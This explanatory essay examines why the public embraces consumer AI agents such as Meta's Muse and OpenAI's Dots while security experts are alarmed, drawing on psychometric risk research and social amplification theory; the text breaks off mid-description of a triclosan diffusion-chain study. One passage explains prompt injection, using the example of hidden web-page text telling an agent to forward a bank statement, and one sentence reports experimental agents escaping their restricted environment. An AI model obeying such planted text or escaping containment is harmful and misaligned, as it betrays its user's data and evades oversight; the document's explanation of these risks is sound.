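# Why public enthusiasm and expert alarm about AI agents diverge

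## What AI agents are, and who counts as the public and as experts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email, editing files or buying things, using access its user has granted. Agents reached a mass consumer market in the autumn of 2026, when Meta and OpenAI each released one, and millions of people have since set one up. Computer security specialists have advised against giving them access to an inbox or a bank account. In opinion polls, however, the general public worries more about AI than academic AI experts do. Both gaps concern risk perception, which is how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from the measured rate at which it does harm.

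### From answering to acting

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, and the person reading decides what to do with it. An agent runs on the same kind of language model, but the software around the model treats some of its output as commands, such as opening a page, searching a mailbox or sending a message. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent stops to ask the user something. An early consumer version, ChatGPT agent, came out in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four.

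Suppose a woman's internet bill has gone up. She gives an AI agent access to her email and a bank card, and tells it to find a cheaper plan and switch her if she would save at least $15 a month. The agent finds her current price and contract terms in her emailed bills, compares offers on other providers' websites, and fills in an order form with her name and address. Before paying, it shows her the price and asks whether to go ahead. She taps yes on her phone while doing something else. The agent then pays with her card, emails the old provider to cancel, and writes a four-line summary, which she reads that evening.

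With a chatbot, she would have pasted in the bill and received a list of cheaper plans, perhaps with a draft cancellation letter, and read them before anything happened. If the chatbot overlooked an early termination fee, she might still catch the mistake, but if the agent overlooked it, she would owe the money by the time she read the summary. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* makes a similar point about ChatGPT's agents, that the consequences of a misunderstood instruction matter more as the agents can finish more on their own.

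Newer agents may also start work without a new instruction. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, keep working between conversations. For example, a user can give one a standing assignment to watch an internet bill (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

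Access is the permission that lets an agent read from an account or act in it. It varies in scope, since permission to read email allows less than permission to send it, and in duration. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes how a Dot asks to sign in to a website, the user checks the address and approves a saved login, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. According to OpenAI, the AI model never sees the password when the login goes through the password manager 1Password. This protects the password but does not limit what the Dot can do once it is signed in.

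An approval request is a prompt for the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Companies differ over which actions should trigger one, and their practices have changed. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained its agent to ask permission for tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks like banking. Users have more say over Dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users set the goals and define what a Dot may do on its own, and OpenAI adds a separate check before a Dot acts. Users must still approve purchases in the United States, through a feature named Wallet.

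Approval requests help defend against deliberate attacks as well as an agent's errors. The attack that most concerns security specialists is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, lead it to act against its user. It works because the loop described above gives the model both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text to obey. In the example, a provider's website might contain a line in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. The attacker needs no password, because the woman has already given the agent access to her mail. An inbox is especially exposed, since anyone who knows the address can send text to it. OpenAI has built defences against such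 attacks into Dots, but Xcelcor reports that the company says some of the danger remains.

### How many people use them

Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, the same figure that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave investors on October 21. He also said, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), that about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used Muse on any given day. Earlier internal data, described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed more than 4 million people using Muse in some way each week, of whom more than 3 million typed at least one request.

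What people do with Muse is better evidence of trust than how many have it, because someone can set up an account without giving Muse access to their email or bank account. Zuckerberg said more than a quarter of the people using Muse shop with it, and their average purchase is above $200. After shopping, people most often connect Muse to services like email and calendars. Plaid, which links bank accounts to apps, told Meta it had not seen comparable activity on any other service. Payment volumes in the first week were high enough that Meta had to work with Stripe, which processes card payments, to raise credit limits.

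Meta has a stake in these numbers because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Outside estimates are similar in size, but they also suggest that advertising drove some of the growth. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. Muse passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days, and 30% of users were still active a week after starting. Over the same period, Muse's share of Meta's advertising spending rose from an estimated 23% in September to 39% in the first weeks of October. Downloads that follow heavy advertising are weaker evidence of enthusiasm than downloads by people who sought out the app themselves.

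The record on Dots mainly covers prices and availability. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to the $20 tier on December 2. OpenAI also switches Dots on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so some people will have one at work without having asked for it. A future count of Dots accounts may therefore not show how many people chose to have one.

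Ten million users is a very large number for a new app, but it is under 3% of the two countries' combined population of about 380 million. Even if every Muse user had no worries at all, this would hardly affect the results of a poll of the whole population.

### Three publics and three kinds of expert

The public includes several groups whose views and habits may have little in common. Pollsters sample the general population, most of whom have never used an agent. When asked about "AI", they may think of job losses or fake videos before they think of an agent managing an inbox. Ordinary agent users are people who set up Muse after seeing an advertisement, or who find that a subscription they already pay for now includes a Dot. They have some direct experience of what an agent does but may know little about how one could be attacked.

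Enthusiastic early adopters seek out new tools and will put up with faults and high prices to have them. They include many of the people who installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. In a briefing that Forlini quotes, OpenAI told reporters that its $100 subscribers were "really eager early adopters" who had helped make Dots more reliable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI started with these subscribers because Dots need a great deal of computing power and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. Findings about this group may not apply to later users, because early adopters often have more technical skill and have chosen a product they know to be unfinished.

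The term "expert" is just as loose. Academic AI researchers study how models learn and how well they perform. Surveys of "AI experts" usually draw on this group, but a specialist in image recognition may know no more about attacks through email than a well-read user does. Computer security specialists study how systems fail under deliberate attack, and most of the public warnings about personal agents come from them. One such specialist, Hed Kovetz, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026) that he would love to have an agent take over some of his administrative work. But he does not trust Muse, Dots or any other commercial agent with his email, banking details or health records, because someone might exploit the agent or it might go beyond its user's instructions. Other specialists had similarly warned in July that the autonomy that makes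 agents valuable also creates vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Asia is racing to adopt AI agents* (2026).

Safety staff at AI companies test models before release and work on ways to control them. They see failures in unreleased systems that outsiders don't, which could make them more alarmed than other experts. Working for the firms that sell the agents could also make them less alarmed, or less willing to voice concern. Their worries extend beyond stolen personal data to systems that get out of human control. TechRadar mentions a small instance from 2026, in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped their restricted environment.

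Some institutions that warn about agents belong to none of these groups. Banks, for example, have raised concerns about customers who give AI systems access to financial accounts (CBS News, *Banks raise concerns as consumers give AI access to financial accounts*). Banks know a good deal about fraud, and they also have a commercial interest in who stands between them and their customers.

### What needs explaining

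The claim that the public is enthusiastic about AI agents and experts are alarmed rests on two different kinds of evidence. The public's enthusiasm shows mainly in behaviour, such as opening accounts, making purchases and connecting calendars. The experts' alarm shows in the attitudes they report when researchers ask them. Polls that ask the general population about AI agents also find worry.

A person's attitude and behaviour can differ without her being confused. She may think an agent somewhat dangerous but use it anyway because it saves her three hours a week. She may worry about what AI will do to her children's jobs and see no connection between that and using an agent to get a refund on a television. Kovetz, by contrast, likes the product but does not use it. A fair comparison of the public and experts would therefore treat attitudes and behaviour separately, but data on experts' behaviour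 is mostly missing because Meta and OpenAI do not sort their users by profession.

Whether experts or the public are more alarmed also depends on the hazard. Security specialists are likely to be more alarmed than Muse users about letting an agent read an inbox, while the general population is more alarmed than academic researchers about whether AI will be good for the country. These results are compatible because they compare different groups on different questions. An explanation of why "people underestimate AI risk", or of why "people fear AI", would get one of the two results wrong.

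On the simplest calculation, giving an agent access is worthwhile when the user's expected gain over a year is greater than the chance of a serious loss that year multiplied by the size of the loss. If the agent saves a user time worth $300 a year and a serious loss would be $5,000, the break-even chance is 6%. A user who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 will therefore grant access, while a specialist who puts it at 1 in 10 will refuse. They differ in a factual estimate, and good records of how often agents cause losses would bring them closer together.

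If the user and the specialist agree that the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 against a gain of $300, but the specialist may still refuse to use the agent. He may believe that no amount of money makes up for exposing health records. He may also count the harm to people whose messages are in the user's inbox and who never chose the agent, while she counts only the harm to herself. They would then disagree about values, which better record-keeping would not resolve.

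Statements about agent safety tend to mix factual claims with judgments about acceptable risk. Kovetz believes that technology firms rushed agents to market without sufficient security measures. Which measures the firms took is a question of fact, but whether they were sufficient depends partly on how much one is willing to lose. Similarly, a user who calls her agent safe may mean that it rarely goes wrong, or that she can accept the consequences when it does. A warning backed by better data is relevant only to the first claim.

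## Psychometric studies of how people judge hazards

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers who considered nuclear power safe wanted to know why much of the public feared it. Their question led to the psychometric paradigm, the main method for studying risk perception. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on the same scales, then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. Psychologists developed it partly in reply to an engineer who had tried to infer people's attitudes from accident statistics.

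### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumed that society finds a tolerable balance between danger and benefit by trial and error. If so, the death rates of established activities reveal how much risk people will accept. Starr compared each activity's death rate with its benefit in dollars, and plotted activities that people choose, such as skiing, separately from those they cannot easily avoid, such as living with electric power. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr also suggested that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

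If this ratio held for AI, it would explain a good deal. A person who sets up an email agent has chosen the risk, while a person who worries about what AI will do to her job has not. (Whether choosing a risk also makes it morally acceptable is a separate question.)

The ratio came from very few data, however. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated the calculation with Starr's own figures. His curve for involuntary risks had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, the best-fitting curve had risk rising with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two curves crossed, so the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk changed with the level of benefit and no single number could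 describe it. Otway and Cohen added that so few points did not really justify fitting curves at all. The position of a point could also depend heavily on how benefit was estimated. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100.

Otway and Cohen also questioned the idea that accident records reveal preferences. People act on how dangerous they believe something to be, and death rates do not measure those beliefs. Likewise, Meta's figure of ten million Muse accounts does not show that ten million people accept the risk of prompt injection, because many of them may never have heard of it.

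Starr called his analysis approximate and exploratory in a 1970 letter to Joshua Lederberg, a biologist who had criticised his work in a newspaper column. He explained that he had counted only deaths as a first step. Otway and Cohen acknowledged his caveats but were more concerned that other people had begun to treat his results as laws of human behaviour.

### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, smoking, surgery, bicycles and food colouring. Some participants judged only the benefits to society and others only the risk of dying. They put the items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item judged twice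 as risky as the lowest got a 20.

All participants then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable. They rated it too high in half of their judgments and acceptable in only 40%. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with.

Finally, participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
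- whether death comes immediately or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far personal skill or diligence can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these scales overlap. For instance, people who consider a risk poorly known to those exposed usually also consider it poorly known to science. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds such overlaps and uses them to describe the items with fewer numbers. If one measured 30 people's height, arm length and shoe size, the three measurements would rise and fall together, and a single score for body size would preserve most of the information. For hazards, factor analysis finds the weighted sum of the nine scales that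 captures as much of the variation among the items as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. Each sum is a factor, and the correlation between a scale and a factor is the scale's loading on it. The researchers choose a name for each factor themselves, based on which scales load on it.

Two factors, which researchers now usually call dread and unknown risk, accounted for 80% of the variation in the 1978 data. Dread combines a gut feeling of fear with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and involuntary exposure. Unknown risk covers harms that are unobservable, new, delayed or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, while bicycles scored low on both.

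These definitions come from later studies by the same researchers. In the original data, involuntary exposure and lack of control loaded on unknown risk instead of dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable*, 2016). Two factors again captured 84% of the variation, but lack of control now loaded mainly on dread, and involuntary exposure loaded about equally on both. People's ranking of the 30 risks had changed little in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Nuclear power had become much less unknown, falling to tenth place on that factor, but it remained highly dreaded.

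Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier lay people judge it to be, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more they favour strict regulation.

### Experts and lay groups

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave the same 30 items to a group of experts on risk and to two more lay groups, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

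| Rank out of 30 (1 = riskiest) | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Across all 30 items, the League's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Active Club's, 0.82 with the students' and 0.59 with the experts', where 1 means an identical order. The lay groups therefore agreed more with one another than with the experts, but the experts still partly agreed with them, and all four groups thought cars and cigarettes were dangerous.

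The researchers then compared the ratings with estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that risk, for them, seemed to mean annual deaths. The lay ratings were only moderately related to the estimates. Lay people asked to estimate annual deaths give answers that roughly resemble the technical estimates, so ignorance of the figures does not fully explain the difference. They take other things into account when asked about "risk". The researchers could predict the League's and the students' ratings almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the participants' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

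The experts rated the hazards on the nine scales much as everyone else did. They too saw nuclear power as catastrophic and dreaded, but none of their nine ratings was related to how risky they judged a hazard to be. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what should count as risk, which is partly a question of values.

Another part of the disagreement was factual. When asked how many deaths nuclear power would cause in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against one in the next year. People whose estimates differ this much will disagree about nuclear power even if they define risk in the same way.

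Security specialists are more alarmed by AI agents than the people who use them, which reverses the earlier pattern. The specialists also lack the kind of statistics that largely supported the experts in 1979. Statisticians had by then counted deaths from cars and surgery for decades, whereas Meta's and OpenAI's consumer agents had been on sale for only about three months by December 2026. A specialist who refuses to connect his inbox to an agent is reasoning mainly from how an attack works, without a long record of losses.

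### The affect heuristic

Dangerous activities tend to have large benefits, because people abandon those that are both dangerous and useless, yet people often judge risk to be lower when they judge benefit to be higher. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who thought a technology highly beneficial tended to think it less risky, and that this link depended on how favourably they felt about the technology overall. To explain this, psychologists proposed the affect heuristic, in which a person judges both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall good or bad feeling about it.

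Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) ran two experiments to test whether people rely on feeling when they judge risks and benefits. In one, some participants made these judgments under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis and should make people rely more on feeling. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In the other, participants received information about only the risks or only the benefits. Telling them that the benefits of nuclear power were high, for example, lowered their judgments of its risk, and telling them that a risk was low raised their judgments of the benefits.

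A good experience with an agent could have the same effect. If an agent gets its user a $300 refund, she learns that it can deal with a shop's refund policy, but almost nothing about how it would respond to hidden instructions in an email. According to the affect heuristic, she will still think it safer than before. Researchers have since collected ratings of risk and benefit for 71 scenarios about AI, which can show whether the two move in opposite directions there as well.

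The inverse relationship does not always appear. Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost no relationship between risk and benefit across their 30 items. But in their study, as in the original, different people rated the risks and the benefits, so the results might not show a feeling that influenced both judgments in the same person. People also differ in how they combine the two judgments, according to a study by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983) that Slovic and colleagues describe. "Polarized" people saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, as the heuristic predicts, while "trade-off oriented" people saw some activities as both dangerous and very useful. Hed Kovetz, the security specialist who would love to have an agent but will not trust one with his email, seems to be trade-off oriented.

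If feelings influence judgments of risk, a friendlier design might make AI seem safer. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested this with 1,256 people, who each asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, whether it was called "David" or a code number, and whether it wrote warmly or like a machine. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

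The results only partly fit the prediction. The warm writing style made the adviser seem slightly more human, but the name made no difference. None of the features changed trust directly. People who saw the adviser as more human considered it more competent, and people who considered it more competent saw less risk in its advice. But before the researchers took trust into account, people who saw the adviser as more human thought its advice slightly riskier. The indirect link between seeing the adviser as human and seeing less risk, through perceived competence, was strongest among people who knew little about finance. Among those who knew more, people who saw the adviser as more human saw more risk in its advice.

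Emotional trust, the sense that the adviser was warm and caring, is the closest thing in the experiment to the good feeling behind the affect heuristic. After Reani and colleagues controlled for perceived competence, emotional trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk or had no clear association, depending on what else they included. All these relationships were weak, and the full set of measures explained about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. The researchers also could not randomly assign how human each participant found the adviser, so the link with trust may have other causes. Their chatbot only gave advice and could not spend anyone's money.

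### An email agent and AI in society

The nine scales can help predict how people might react to AI. The table below rates a personal agent with access to its user's email and bank card, as an ordinary user might see it, and "AI in society", as a member of the public might understand the phrase in an opinion poll. The ratings are inferences from how agents work and what people commonly worry about, not survey results, and another person could reasonably rate any of them a point or two higher or lower.

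| Scale | Email agent | AI in society | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 2 | 6 | A user sets up her own agent, though some employers switch one on by default. Nobody can opt out of AI's effects on jobs or news. |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4 | 5 | A wrong payment shows up quickly, but stolen data may surface months later. Many feared social effects would take years. |
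| Known (1) to unknown (7) to those exposed | 5 | 6 | Few users know what prompt injection is. Fewer people could say how AI will affect them personally. |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to science | 4 | 6 | Specialists understand the attacks but lack good figures on how often they succeed. Researchers disagree about AI's larger effects. |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 5 | 2 | A user grants permissions, approves purchases and can disconnect the agent. One person has little influence over how AI develops. |
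| New (1) to old (7) | 2 | 2 | Both are recent. |
| Chronic (1) to catastrophic (7) | 2 | 6 | An error usually affects one account. People can imagine AI harming millions at once. |
| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 2 | 5 | An agent that sorts mail resembles ordinary software. AI in general brings to mind lost jobs, weapons and machines out of control. |
| Not fatal (1) to fatal (7) | 1 | 4 | A stolen bank statement kills nobody. Most AI harms do not either, but some of those people fear would. |

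A rough dread score is the average of the five scales that belong to dread in its standard definition, with the control scale reversed so that a high number means little control. The email agent scores 2.0 and AI in society 5.4. The same calculation on Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 ratings gives 2.4 for bicycles and 5.6 for nuclear power. The theory therefore predicts that an ordinary user will be calm about her email agent, which scores close to a bicycle, and that the public will be alarmed about AI in general, which scores close to nuclear power.

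The two are much closer on unknown risk. Averaging the other four scales, with newness reversed, gives 4.8 for the agent and 5.8 for AI in society, both higher than any of the 30 items in 2013. Across those 30 items, people tended to give lower risk ratings to the more unknown hazards. Food colouring had the highest average on the four scales, at 4.5, but was among the three items people considered least risky. The overall pattern may arise partly because familiar hazards like handguns and smoking are also deadly. Still, a hazard that inspires little dread does not seem to feel dangerous just because it is new and poorly understood.

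Unfamiliarity may matter more after something goes wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which 78 students considered an accident that killed one or two people and rated how strongly it would warn that similar or worse accidents could follow. This "signal potential" correlated 0.71 with unknown risk, 0.58 with dread, and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests to them that nobody has the technology under control. By the same logic, a theft carried out through an email agent could alarm people more than its cost would suggest, because it would reveal a danger most of them had not considered.

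The original scales concern the risk of death and injury, so they fit agents poorly in that respect. An email agent scores low on fatality however bad its security is. A questionnaire designed for agents would instead cover the loss of savings or the exposure of private records. If users gave the agent a 5 on such a scale, its dread score would rise from 2.0 to 2.8, still much lower than the score for AI in society.

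Changing the rater makes a bigger difference. A security specialist might rate control at 2, because an attack can arrive in an ordinary email that the user never opens, and catastrophe at 5, because one successful technique could work against millions of agents. Those two changes raise the dread score to 3.2. Someone whose private messages are in the user's inbox would also rate the risk as involuntary.

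### How well the theory holds up

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the theory seems to explain so much largely because researchers usually average everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns. This removes the differences between people, so the averages may show a neat relationship that hardly exists in any one person's judgments.

Slovic and colleagues studied the same problem in the early 1980s, before Sjöberg's criticism, using ratings from 95 lay people. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. They then took one hazard at a time and asked whether the people who dreaded it most also thought it riskiest. The average correlation was only 0.19. It was 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles, the two cases they reported in detail. Dread therefore accounted for about 46% of the variation in average perceived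 risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the variation between people judging the same hazard.

They had expected low figures for two reasons. Individual ratings contain careless errors that averaging removes. And if everybody dreads nuclear power, differences in dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues (1982) avoided the second problem by choosing people who disagreed. They surveyed 367 people, including environmental campaigners, car wash attendants and nuclear engineers, and found among them many of the relationships that earlier studies had found across hazards.

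Both reasons are plausible, but the low figures still limit what the theory can explain. The evidence is strongest for comparisons between hazards, such as an email agent and AI in society. The ratings explain much less about why two people judge the same hazard differently, for example why one person connects her bank account to Muse and her neighbour refuses.

Common summaries of this research overstate the evidence that people fear what they have not chosen and cannot control. In the data from the 95 lay people, neither voluntariness nor control correlated noticeably with perceived risk, whether across hazards (−0.05 and −0.07) or within them (−0.08 and −0.09). Fox-Glassman and Weber did find that involuntary hazards seemed riskier once they adjusted for the other scales. But in the same analysis, controllable hazards also seemed riskier, which is the opposite of the usual claim. With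 only 30 items and nine overlapping scales, results like these are unstable.

Newer work also casts doubt on whether choice and control are part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, analysed how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, felt dread and fatal consequences grouped together in all four cases, as did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But in two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. A defender of the original theory could reply that factors found across 30 different hazards need not reappear when people rate a single disease. A separate dimension for choice and control would still be useful for AI agents, because these are the main differences between someone who installs an agent and someone who only lives among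 people who use them.

The prediction about email agents does not depend on where these two scales belong. If the dread score includes only catastrophe, felt dread and fatality, the agent scores 1.7 and AI in society scores 5.0, so the contrast stays about the same.

Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed studies comparing experts with lay people and found little good evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In later ones, the experts and the public also differed in social and demographic characteristics that affect how people judge risk. The choice of lay group can matter too. In the 1979 rankings, the business people of the Active Club put nuclear power seven places lower than the League did. It would be unwise to treat the gap between 1 and 20 as a general measure of how far experts and the public disagree.

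Another objection is that participants can respond only to the scales they are given. Slovic and colleagues cite research by Earle and Lindell, who asked people open-ended questions about hazardous industrial sites. Nobody mentioned harm to future generations, although people had expressed concern about it when asked about it in a questionnaire. Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar hazards were and got different results from those the scales produced. For example, people saw homicide as similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings were very different from theirs. A new user might likewise think of an email agent as a kind of email program and carry over her attitude to email, without considering control or catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues accepted that no single map of risk perception is correct, and recommended using several methods together.

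The broadest criticism is that questionnaires leave out social and political forces. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychometric studies ignore the social processes that help determine which dangers a society fears and which it overlooks. Otway and Thomas were more cynical, claiming that arguments about risk are often really about whether the institutions making decisions are legitimate and distribute harms and benefits fairly. Slovic and colleagues answered that knowing how people think about risk can still inform policy, and that the findings can be used to challenge political assumptions as well as support them. They also agreed that political and social forces shape how people respond to hazards, in ways researchers did not yet fully understand.

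## Social amplification theory: how concern spreads or fades

Few people have seen a reactor fail or lost money to prompt injection. People mostly learn about such dangers from journalists, companies and friends, and psychometric ratings do not show how that information reached them or changed on the way. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for studying this. Paul Slovic, one of the founders of the psychometric paradigm, co-wrote the paper. In this framework, public concern about a hazard can rise (amplification) or fall (attenuation) as information passes through media, institutions and social groups.

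Researchers developed social amplification theory to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and large economic losses. One of their main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity it released. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation, and increased opposition to nuclear power. An analysis that counted only deaths would have left out almost all of these consequences.

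### From an event to its ripples

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of a polluted well. The event produces signals, which are pieces of information about the hazard. Any person or organization that receives a signal and passes it on is an "amplification station". Stations include scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends. Each can handle only a fraction of the information it receives, so it selects some, interprets it, and adds its judgment of what matters.

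This selection can begin before the public hears anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. People were already worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two sources, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed people to the chemical through the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from air.

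Kasperson and colleagues listed four features of information that affect how much concern it causes:

- **Volume.** Repeated stories keep attention on a hazard and remind people of earlier accidents, even if the coverage is balanced.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people may conclude that nobody understands the danger.
- **Drama.** During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor frightened people around the world.
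- **Symbolism.** Calling a waste site a "dump" brings to mind more than the word's literal meaning.

People then respond to what they have heard. They use mental shortcuts such as the affect heuristic, compare their views with their friends' views, and consider whether the event is a sign of worse to come. They may also start avoiding a place or product, which the researchers call stigma.

These responses have further effects, which the researchers compare to ripples in a pond. For example, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, regardless of the producer. These effects can even increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdowns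 and restarts are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

Concern about one technology can also spread to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops in which members of the British public discussed machines and other methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants remembered official assurances that fracking for gas was safe, so they were less trusting of assurances about carbon removal.

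### How concern fades

The same framework covers attenuation, in which hazards attract less concern than experts think they deserve. The 1988 examples included smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are cancer-causing mould toxins found in peanut butter. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger. Personal experience often contributes to it. Each uneventful car journey makes driving feel safer, although it is weak evidence about the chance of a fatal crash.

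Roger and Jeanne Kasperson returned to the subject in a 1991 essay on what they called hidden hazards. Some hazards stay hidden because their effects are slow and spread over a wide area. Others mainly harm people on the margins of society, who get less attention from the media and government. Still others come from activities that a society values so highly that it plays down the harm.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, is a good example of attenuation. It is the leading cause of lung cancer among non-smokers and the second leading cause among smokers, according to *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a study of radon and public opinion in Spain. Estimates of its share of all lung cancers range from 3% to 14%, depending on the country and the method used. The World Health Organization recognised radon as a carcinogen in 1988, but public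 awareness is still low.

The framework's stages help explain why. Radon rarely produces an event, because it has no colour, smell or taste and people can live with it for decades without symptoms. A household won't notice it unless someone measures the gas. Journalists have little to report, because the source is natural and there is nobody to blame. *Radon Risk and Remediation* suggests that the same number of cancers from a manufactured product would cause widespread outrage. People who hear about radon tend to think it will not harm them. Fixing a house can also be expensive, which gives sellers and estate agents a reason not to mention radon. As a result, few people take the measurements that could alert them.

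Attenuation does not always last. The 2022 paper describes a study in which Cantor and colleagues found that the public response to the American opioid crisis remained muted before 2011 even as warning signs increased, which allowed the crisis to grow. Media attention then rose, and people began to look for someone to hold responsible.

Amplified concern can also fade, though not always completely. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. After worrying but unpublished findings led to heavy media coverage, people saw the food as riskier and less beneficial. Their concern seemed to subside as coverage declined, but they still saw fewer benefits at least a year later.

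### Passing a message along a chain

Real events involve too many influences to show what happens when one person tells another about a risk. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied this step in a laboratory, using information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views, taken from the first page of Google results. That person then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The chains had 7 to 12 people, and the researchers analysed the first ten positions.

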